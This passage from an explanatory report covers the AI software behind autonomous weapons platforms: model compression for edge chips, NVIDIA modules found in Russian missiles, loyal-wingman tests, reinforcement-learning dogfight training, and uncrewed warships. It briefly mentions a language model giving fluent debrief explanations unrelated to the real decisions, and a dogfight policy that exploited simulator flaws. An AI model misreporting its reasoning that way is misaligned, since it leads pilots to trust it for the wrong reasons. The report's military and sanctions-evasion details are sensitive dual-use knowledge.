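The small gains at the bottom are probably noise. If memory is the limit, a larger model with coarser weights is usually the better choice. The 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and the 3.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits both take up about 5 gigabytes (the parameter counts in their names exclude the vocabulary tables), but the larger one scores 77.3% and the smaller one 71.4%.

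The loss of accuracy on a mission may be larger than these averages, because the tests used short texts and *ReSET* (2026) warns that rounding errors can build up over long chains of reasoning. Accuracy also depends on the choice of 4-bit format. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of 10% between NVFP4 and MXFP4, and cut it to less than 1% with two corrections.

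Converting a mixture-of-experts model to NVFP4 can also damage the experts it seldom uses. The format needs a fixed scale for the numbers that flow through each expert, and engineers set it by running sample text through the model. If too few samples reach an expert, its scale may be too small, and the format then cuts off its largest values. The K2-Horizon team avoided this by sending every sample through every expert. This could matter a great deal on a weapon, because rare situations may be the important ones and an average test score would hardly reveal the damage.

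Small vision networks also lose accuracy at low precision. *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) tested six image classifiers, which lost between 3.0 and 5.6 percentage points when each group of eight numbers shared a scale. A drone's image detector already fits in tens of megabytes, so its developers have little reason to accept that loss unless the chip is very small or power is very limited.

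### Distillation and pruning

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can be trained on text the teacher generated, or on the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer. If the teacher's output for an image is 70% fighter, 25% training aircraft and 5% airliner, the student learns that fighters look more like training aircraft than like airliners, which it could not learn from the label "fighter" alone.

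In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its 671-billion-parameter model, R1, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. A 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 55.5%. Both students run comfortably on a Jetson. On Thor, Maheshwari measured 83 tokens a second for the larger and 305 for the smaller, again with up to eight requests at once. A student usually does best on the kinds of problem covered by its teacher's examples, so a model distilled on mathematics may be no help with radar tracks.

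Pruning removes weights, or whole sections of a network, that contribute little to the output. Developers then usually retrain what is left to recover some of the lost accuracy. Removing whole sections shrinks the model on any hardware, but removing scattered weights helps only if the chip can skip the gaps. Thor can skip them when they follow a regular pattern, and NVIDIA's headline figure of 2,070 trillion operations a second relies on this. The figure for an unpruned model is 1,035 trillion. The loss of accuracy depends on how much the developers remove and how long they retrain, so they have to measure it for each model and task.

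### How capable are models of this size?

Small models have improved so quickly that parameter counts from even two years ago are a poor guide to capability. With its speed add-on, the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* scored 93% on the same 2024 contest, well above DeepSeek's much larger R1. The 2024 questions may have leaked into its training data, but it also scored 90% on the 2026 contest. It fixed 72% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

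Larger models still do better on tests of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71%, the 36-billion one 81% and the 375-billion one 86%. Models below 7 billion parameters were noticeably worse at recognising physical hazards and getting facts right. But going from 7 billion to 36 billion parameters made little difference on τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank, and both models completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

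Some of these scores also required more time than a platform may have. The tests that compared the 16-bit and 4-bit models allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer, which would take 20 minutes to generate at 55 tokens a second and more than three hours at 5.5. A model that has to answer within seconds cannot reason for nearly that long and may do considerably worse. None of these tests involved sonar, radar or tactics, so they show that capable models fit on a platform, but not that they can do military work.

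### Embedded chips in recovered weapons

Russia's weapons show that small AI computers easily reach the battlefield. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service announced it had found an NVIDIA Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies it as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 10-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* dates the module to March 2025, three years after NVIDIA stopped selling to Russia. The intelligence service said the missile may use AI, but no one can tell from the board alone what software it ran.

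Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons and found nine NVIDIA records among 6,377. They cover reconnaissance drones, Lancet loitering munitions and Shahed-type attack drones as well as the missile. The records list types of component, so they do not show how many weapons contained each component.

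Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, points out that the United States controls exports of AI accelerators but not of hardware that can run models locally. The US Commerce Department's October 2023 export rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main control did not apply to a chip that scored below 4,800 and was neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Thor scores about 4,140 and the H200 about 15,800. The older Jetsons score far lower than Thor, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many ordinary graphics cards.

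Sanctions on Russia are broader, but sellers evade them. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* summarises an investigation of customs data by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Yle found that more than 300 companies, in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, had supplied Russia with NVIDIA products since the full-scale invasion. Most of the goods were on US or EU sanctions lists, and most of the companies made only one sale. The total of more than €100 million covers all NVIDIA products, not just embedded modules. Used modules are even harder to trace, and NVIDIA said after the missile find that many resellers offer second-hand Jetsons.

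The quantities are also small. A drone needs one module, whereas a data centre for training large models needs thousands of accelerators in one place. TechRadar mentions reported Russian plans to build 11,000 strike drones in a single month. If each drone carried a module as heavy as Thor, the modules would weigh less than four tonnes in total.

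## What do loyal-wingman aircraft run today?

The US Air Force's two loyal wingmen, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, have flown with three rival mission-autonomy programs: Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, Shield AI's Hivemind, and Anduril's own Lattice. During 2026 the tests advanced from basic airmanship to a fighter pilot directing a drone in flight, then to two drones flying long-range tactics together. The Air Force and the vendors have not published the size of the models in these programs or how much of the software is trained rather than written by hand.

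### Three programs that fit two aircraft

The Air Force has wanted pilot software that can move between aircraft since at least 2018, when its research laboratory was running the Skyborg project. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, the CCA programme makes software portable through A-GRA, the government-owned interface between flight and mission autonomy. Bradley of Shield AI told the magazine that adapting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes only weeks.

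Five companies were working on mission autonomy in July 2024, but officials refused to name them, citing security. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that the Air Force confirmed in February 2026 that it had chosen Collins and Shield AI. The service paired Collins with General Atomics and Shield AI with Anduril for flight tests. The pairs are not exclusive, since Bradley says Shield AI must also be able to fly the General Atomics aircraft in simulation. The Air Force never confirmed Anduril as one of the five, and Anduril seems to have developed Lattice for the CCA at its own expense.

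In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programmes, argues that the interface lets the Air Force replace a disappointing software vendor without replacing the aircraft. But Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing CCA tactics, has pointed out that the software programs are not equally capable. A fighter pilot who has learned what to expect from one program may have to start again after a swap or a major update.

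### Flight tests in 2026

Sidekick was the first of the three to fly a CCA, in the four-hour YFQ-42A test in early February. Later that month, the YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Lattice in mid-flight. It took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind performed a series of test tasks. Lattice then repeated them before the aircraft landed. Shield AI says in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) that its part included "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors". Flying both programs through the same tasks on one aircraft is a good way to compare them, but the companies released no scores. Jensen likened this stage to teaching a student pilot to stay inside a block of airspace and avoid other aircraft.

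Hivemind had already done harder tasks on other aircraft. It scored a simulated air-to-air kill with General Atomics' MQ-20 drone in June 2025. That December, it flew two of the Navy's BQM-177A target drones alongside a virtual F-18 against computer-generated enemies, according to a company release carried by ASDNews (2026). In such tests, real drones fly while software feeds them the positions of simulated aircraft. This is cheaper and safer than flying against real opponents, but the simulated ones behave only as their programmers expect.

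A YFQ-42A was destroyed when it crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, which determine how strongly the aircraft responds when a control surface moves. The autopilot was a newly designed, high-performance one, according to the company's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the Air Force took part in the review and that flights resumed after six weeks. The only CCA crash reported so far therefore came from flight autonomy, the layer that engineers understand best, and not from the mission software above it.

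The programme continued despite the pause. In the spring, the Experimental Operations Unit, Jensen's command, held an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base (U.S. Air Force, *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In July, the YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, an AIM-120, which is built for targets beyond visual range (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*).

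Both types also flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters did not control them until early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The pilot gave high-level tactical orders, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs. F-22 pilots had practised on a stand-in, the MQ-20, in November 2025 and again early in 2026. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes the second test, in which the pilot changed the drone's waypoints, set it to patrol, and had it engage simulated threats. The October flight showed that a pilot can direct a real CCA in the same way, but it involved only one drone, and managing two or more during a fight will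 be harder.

Two drones flew together on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind kept the CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) identifies the drones as FQ-44As and places the flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The account of the flight comes from Shield AI (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The account is evidence that Hivemind can coordinate two aircraft, which is an advance on February, but no one has published a measure of how well the tactics would work against a capable enemy.

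The YFQ-42A fired its first missile, also an AIM-120, in late November. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was digital. The test therefore showed that a missile can leave the internal weapons bay safely, but not that the aircraft can find and hit an enemy.

Exercise Emerald Flag, in Florida, is the next and largest test, and it has no results yet. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in early December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit says in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) that the exercise will be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA chain of action, and the first time CCAs join older and newer crewed fighters in a mock offensive. He expects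 the CCAs' part to be small. Emerald Flag usually concentrates on networks and command systems, so it may reveal more about radios and controls than about the software's tactical skill.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA did much of the earlier work. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought at close range in simulated F-16s, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Shield AI bought Heron the following year.

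The result was less decisive than the score suggests. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor can do. Heron's program also won many of its points with head-on gun attacks. Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because the two aircraft may collide, but a collision in the simulator could not kill a pilot.

DARPA next put learned policies into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can also imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two closed to within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but, according to DARPA, never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.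 DARPA did not disclose who won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the X-62A, under software control, chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard.

### How developers train a policy and put it on an aircraft

Developers first need a simulator. For a dogfight, it mostly has to model the physics of two aircraft, which engineers know well from wind tunnels and flight records. The simulator gives the policy a list of numbers perhaps ten times a second, such as its own speed and height and the opponent's distance and direction. The policy returns settings for the stick and throttle, and the simulator works out where both aircraft go next.

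The developers also write a reward, a formula that scores each moment. It might give one point for every second the opponent is in the gunsight, take one away when the positions are reversed, and take away a hundred for hitting the ground. Training looks for the weights that give the highest average total:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

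The policy starts with random weights and usually crashes within seconds. It flies thousands of engagements, varying its actions a little each time. For each action, the training algorithm compares the total points that followed with the total it predicted from that situation. If the prediction was 10 points and the policy got 12, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that action more likely next time. If the policy got 7, it makes the action less likely. Over many engagements, these small corrections produce recognisable tactics.

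Simulation makes the necessary amount of practice feasible. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed produce more than a year of flying every hour. The opponent is often an earlier copy of the same policy, so it improves during training. But a policy that fights only itself may learn tricks that fail against other opponents, so developers usually add opponents with different styles.

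The simulator never exactly matches the aircraft. The real engine may respond more slowly, for example, and the sensors may be noisier. One remedy is to randomly vary the simulated aircraft's weight, engine response, sensor errors and delays between engagements, so that the policy learns to fly a range of aircraft instead of just one. Engineers then freeze the network's weights and run the policy on the real flight computer with simulated sensor data. Next, the policy flies the real aircraft within strict limits. On the X-62A, a safety pilot is also aboard. The engineers compare the flight recordings with the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator, and retrain the policy.

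The resulting network can be tiny. One with 100 inputs, two layers of 256 units each and four outputs has about 93,000 parameters, which take up less than 200 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Any flight computer can run it ten times a second.

### Why combat beyond visual range is harder

AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat at longer ranges. Longer-range combat matters more for loyal wingmen because their main air-to-air weapon so far, the AIM-120, is a long-range missile.

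One difficulty is the delay between an action and its result. In a gun fight, a good turn is rewarded within seconds. But suppose two jets are 80 kilometres apart and approaching each other at 300 metres a second each. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second takes about a minute to arrive. If the policy makes ten decisions a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward five seconds away keeps 61% of its value, while a reward a minute away keeps only about 0.2%, so the policy learns almost nothing from a hit. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the one-minute figure to 55%, but the total reward then includes many more events that the decision did not cause, which makes the learning signal noisier. A common alternative is to have one policy choose a manoeuvre every few seconds, such as turning away or closing in, and another program fly it. With a decision every five seconds, a hit one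 minute later keeps 89% of its value even when γ is 0.99.

The information is also worse at long range. A one-degree sensor error misplaces an aircraft by 17 metres at a distance of one kilometre and by 1.4 kilometres at 80 kilometres. The enemy may jam the radar, and it may be unclear whether a missile is already on its way. The policy has to keep track of several possible situations at once, and may have to spend time or reveal the aircraft's position to find out which is true.

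Long-range fights also usually involve groups. If each of four aircraft chooses among ten manoeuvres, the group has 10,000 possible combinations instead of ten. The simulator is also less reliable, because the outcome depends on the enemy's missiles, radars and jammers, whose details are secret. An aircraft whose policy was trained on a wrong guess about a missile's range may turn away too late every time.

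DARPA's programme for this problem, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), covers fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. It has two main strands. The first builds faster models of sensors and weapons that also estimate their own error. A detailed radar simulation can be too slow for the millions of engagements that training requires, so developers can train a quick approximation of it and correct the approximation as flight data comes in. The second develops software that lets several aircraft divide up tasks and change tactics during a fight. DARPA planned to test the results on crewed F-16s before moving to uncrewed aircraft.

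The Air Force is also testing AI with real sensors. In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared search pod to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The live target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). These tests were much closer to real combat than the 2020 contest. An infrared sensor gives a target's direction but doesn't directly measure its distance, so the software has to work with incomplete information.

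The VENOM project is making more aircraft available for such work. It has modified several F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun.

### Programmes in other countries

Other countries have had similar successes, some earlier. The table separates what each programme has publicly demonstrated from what its backers have only announced or have not explained.

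| Aircraft | Demonstrated | Announced or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur (Sweden and Germany) | Centaur flew long-range engagements in 2025 with a pilot aboard | Helsing's own uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | Destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025 | How much of its mission software is learned |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Destroyed a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile in November 2025 | How much of the attack the software handled by itself |
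| GJ-11 (China) | Appeared in official video flying beside a J-20 fighter in November 2025 | Control by a J-20 crew, which state television has shown in animation |

Centaur is the closest foreign equivalent to DARPA's work. Helsing, a German defence company, trained it with reinforcement learning and flew it three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 on a Gripen E, a crewed fighter made by Sweden's Saab. Centaur steered the aircraft through engagements beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. These flights took place more than a year before Hivemind flew long-range combat manoeuvres with CCAs, but the Gripen E's pilot could take over at any time.

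The MQ-28 has the best-documented missile shot. According to Boeing, the manufacturer, a crewed F/A-18F found and tracked the target and shared the data. An operator aboard an E-7A, an airborne radar aircraft, supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the engagement. The drone adjusted its position and fired. In 2026 the MQ-28 also flew with an American F-15EX during the exercise Valiant Shield (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*), though it is not part of the US CCA programme.

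Kızılelma tracked its target with its own radar, so it depended less on other aircraft for targeting than the MQ-28 did. This is weak evidence of autonomy, since a remote crew can also operate a drone's radar and give the order to fire. The evidence for the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, is even weaker, because video of two aircraft side by side cannot show which aircraft or ground station was in control.

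### Who fires, and what is still secret

According to official statements, a person is in charge of releasing weapons. The panel speakers quoted earlier said that operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the shot. The Air Force's account of preparing the YFQ-42A for live fire is consistent with this. According to the service, earlier flights with inert weapons checked the data link to the weapon and made sure that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). One of Bartlett's questions for Emerald Flag, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?", also suggests that a person designates the target and the aircraft then acts on that choice.

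The Air Force also describes the CCA flight tests as "semi-autonomous". This doesn't settle the matter, because the Air Force may not be using the term as Directive 3000.09 defines it for weapons. The statement is about flying with new mission software, so the word may mean only that a person was supervising.

None of these statements explains what the software may do between the operator's approval and the launch. An approval might cover one tracked aircraft or any hostile aircraft in an area. It might lapse after a few seconds, or still hold if the radar loses the target and then finds what looks like the same one. These details would decide whether the system counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, even though a person gives approval in both cases.

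The onboard computers are secret too. The F-22 tests with the MQ-20 used a module called the Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment, but the name doesn't indicate its processor or memory. A fighter-sized drone could carry the hardware to run a model with 100 billion parameters or more, but none of the tasks that CCAs have publicly performed clearly requires one. These tasks include patrolling, changing route, holding formation and manoeuvring against a distant aircraft. Small policies and hand-written rules could do all of them, though outsiders can't tell whether they did.

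The clearest official request for a language model is for debriefing after landing. Fighter pilots review each mission together, and Jensen wants to do the same with a CCA by asking a language model what the autonomy did at a given moment and why. This capability is still in development. The model would not have to run on the aircraft, because a computer on the ground could analyse the flight recordings. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a separate language model could give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the mission software reached its decision. A pilot who believed that explanation would trust the wingman for the wrong reasons.

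## What do autonomous warships and submarines run?

Autonomous warships run two main kinds of software. One tracks the ship's surroundings and steers, much as mission autonomy does on a loyal wingman. The other operates the engines, pumps and generators, which a crew would normally look after. An aircraft needs much less of the second kind because mechanics can repair it when it lands after a few hours, whereas a ship may be weeks from the nearest mechanic. Navies and suppliers have named many of these programs but published little about the models inside them.

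### A ship with nobody to repair it

DARPA built the *Defiant* for year-long voyages without a crew, under its No Manning Required Ship programme. The ship has no bunks, galley or passageways. TWZ's *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* (2025) reports that the programme aimed for 90% availability over the year, which would allow about 36 days out of action. Ryan Maatta, an engineer at Serco, which designed the ship, said in April 2025 that it had met DARPA's requirements, though it was still in dock trials at the time.

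DARPA calls the perception and navigation software "executive autonomy". Naval Technology identifies it as GuardianAI, from the company MarineAI, and says it handles awareness of the surroundings, routing and obstacle avoidance. Software of this type usually combines radar, cameras and the positions that large ships broadcast by radio into one list of nearby vessels, then plans a route among them. It has more time than aircraft software because a ship at 10 knots covers only about 300 metres a minute.

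A separate company, Beier Integrated Systems, supplied the machinery control. If a cooling pump starts to fail on a crewed ship, an engineer might hear the change in its sound and go to look. On an uncrewed ship, the control software has to detect the fault from sensor readings alone, such as temperature, pressure or vibration, then start a standby pump and perhaps slow the engine. It also has to pass the ship's new top speed to the navigation software, because a turn that avoids a tanker at 20 knots may not avoid it at 8.

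Software can switch to a spare pump only if the designers fitted one. The table shows the chance that at least one pump still works at the end of a voyage if all of them run continuously and each fails independently and at random, after an average of 10,000 hours. Under these assumptions, a single pump's chance of lasting *t* hours is e^(−t/10,000).

| Pumps fitted | After 90 days | After one year |
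|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 42% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 88% |

DARPA's goal is for the *Defiant* to operate for a year, but Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a supplier's press release, gives a figure of "up to 90 days". A year is far harder because a ship has hundreds of parts that can fail. The supplier, Arc, is building a new electrical system that monitors itself and recovers from faults without help. Operators will also be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to require a technician. Arc announced the work in November 2026, and there are no results from sea yet.

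### The *Defiant*'s sea trials

The *Defiant* left Port Angeles, Washington, in early September 2025 and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, averaging about 9 knots. There, according to DARPA, it used its autonomy system to enter and leave harbour and dock several times, and it reached nearly 20 knots. It also connected to a refuelling hose and took on water in place of fuel, with nobody aboard. At 9 knots, the ship would cover its full range of 7,000 nautical miles in about a month, so longer voyages would require refuelling.

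After another 1,000 nautical miles in the open ocean, the ship reached Long Beach at the end of September. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. In late March, improvements to its navigation and machinery software were in final acceptance trials.

DARPA has not said what faults, if any, led to the winter changes. The second ocean trip took less than two weeks, so the published trials show that the ship can sail without a crew for days, but not whether it can do so for months. The trials also did not test it as a warship, since Maatta said DARPA's demonstration would include no mission systems. He suggested that the *Defiant* could later carry extra missiles for destroyers, with a person always involved in the decision to fire.

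### Turning collision rules into software

Every ship, crewed or not, has to avoid hitting other ships. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, adopted in 1972, are written for a trained person keeping watch. They require action "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship, but don't specify minutes or metres, so programmers of autonomous ships have to choose those numbers.

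The first step is to work out whether another vessel will come too close. If **r** is its position relative to the ship and **v** is its velocity relative to the ship, and both keep their course and speed, then:

time to closest approach = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ (**v** · **v**)

closest distance = |**r** + **v** × time|

Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another vessel, 3 nautical miles ahead and 3 to the right, is heading west at 12 knots. The formulas give a closest approach of 0.47 nautical miles in about 13 minutes. The programmers' threshold determines whether that counts as a risk of collision. If they chose 1 nautical mile, the ship has to respond.

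Next, the software classifies the encounter. A vessel is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. Two vessels meeting head-on should both turn right. The rules define head-on as "nearly reciprocal" courses, so programmers must again choose a figure. In this example the paths cross, and the uncrewed ship has to give way because the other vessel is on its right. It should also avoid passing in front of that vessel.

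A planner can then test possible courses and speeds. Turning 30 degrees to the right would raise the closest distance to 0.83 nautical miles, still below the threshold. A 45-degree turn would raise it to 1.44 nautical miles and take the ship behind the other vessel. One common method scores each option by adding penalties for collision risk, breaches of the rules and distance from the planned route, with by far the largest penalty for collision. The planner picks the option with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every few seconds.

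None of this arithmetic needs machine learning. A trained model is more useful for recognising what the other vessel is, because a powered ship must normally keep clear of vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre. Crews signal these conditions with lights and shapes on the mast, which a camera may miss in rain or haze.

Some of the rules are hard to write as code even with perfect perception. A ship that has right of way must at first keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way, and must do so if the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. A human officer judges when to act partly from experience of how other crews behave. When several vessels are nearby, the correct turn to avoid one may steer the ship towards another, and the rules allow a ship to depart from them to avoid immediate danger. Simulations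 can cover thousands of such encounters, but they depend on assumptions about how people on the other vessels will react.

Crews on other vessels also have to be able to see an uncrewed vessel. In August 2024, a recreational motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed research boat that was collecting water samples for the US government. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that National Transportation Safety Board investigators found the boat hard to detect and poorly monitored. The board made six safety recommendations in October 2026. According to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026), it also found that no standard covers how visible such vessels must be or how they should avoid collisions.

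### The Navy's marketplace for uncrewed ships

The US Navy has decided to buy uncrewed ships that companies have already developed rather than pay for more prototypes. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that the Navy had cancelled a competition called the Modular Attack Surface Craft. They argued that industry's investment and technology were mature enough, and that the fleet needed ships sooner than traditional prototyping could deliver. The Navy is replacing the competition with a "marketplace" in which a company that passes a sea test can receive a production contract without competing again.

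The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) gives the main requirements as a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet, with up to 25 tonnes of payload. About two dozen designs competed. The U.S. Navy (2026) announced the seven finalists on 29 May and promised $15 million to each company that passed. Navy Leaders' *Seven Firms Make US Navy MUSV In-Water Tests Shortlist* lists several of their software partners.

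| Company | Autonomy software or partner | Result announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Galliano Marine Services | Anduril | Order for 10 vessels |
| HII | Its own, Odyssey | Order for 10 vessels |
| Saronic | Its own | Order for 10 vessels |
| Leidos | Its own | $15 million |
| PacMar | HavocAI | $15 million |
| Sea Machines | Its own | $15 million |
| Birdon | Mythos AI | No award listed |

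The tests covered whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The ships will cost about $40 million each, and the first should arrive before October 2027. The awards show the Navy was satisfied with three of the designs, but without published scores, outsiders cannot tell how often a person had to intervene or how the vessels handled crowded water.

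Two excluded companies, Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy, challenged the selection in court. The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN's New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that a judge found the Navy had treated Saildrone's proposal arbitrarily and ordered a new evaluation. Until that evaluation is done, the Navy may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 ships should cost about $1.2 billion, so the ruling does not have to delay them.

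MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) says that HII's Odyssey software plans missions, coordinates several vehicles, and uses AI to recognise and identify other vessels. HII delivered two small boats running Odyssey for tests in December 2025, including trials in degraded conditions. The description comes largely from the company and does not include error rates or specify which functions use trained models.

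### Accidents with drone boats

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 involved much smaller boats. On 23 June, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports that a person had sent "an inadvertent command" to the drone.

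Several weeks later, a drone boat that appeared to be a Saronic Corsair stopped unexpectedly off California. While operators tried to diagnose a software problem, a BlackSea boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, and rode over the stopped boat's foredeck. The BlackSea boat then apparently continued on its course.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source.

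It is plausible, though, because one company often builds the boat and another writes the software that directs it. The Navy has a standard for connecting the two, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, which is similar in role to the Air Force's A-GRA. But even if both programs use the same message format, they may have conflicting information about which of them is in control, or whether the boat is under tow. The second accident also shows that stopping in response to a fault can be unsafe, because nearby vessels may not detect the boat or expect it to stop.

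The Navy has continued to use both types. In July 2026, attack drone boats struck the retired assault ship *Peleliu* during a Pacific exercise, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX*. Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026) identifies the boats as the BlackSea model, running Anduril's Lattice, and says that Corsairs have struck an Iranian submarine repair facility. Larger vessels are also entering service. In October, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that a medium uncrewed vessel was on its first deployment.

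### Uncrewed submarines

Submarines have the strongest case for making decisions on board because radio barely reaches them. At low frequencies, a signal in seawater falls to 37% of its strength over a distance in metres of roughly:

250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

Navies send messages to submerged submarines by radio at about 20,000 hertz. In seawater, a signal at this frequency loses about 63% of its strength every 1.8 metres, so only about 0.4% remains 10 metres down. The much higher frequencies that satellites use fade out within centimetres. With an enormous transmitter on shore, a navy can still send short text orders to a submarine near the surface. The submarine cannot reply the same way because it has no room for such a large antenna.

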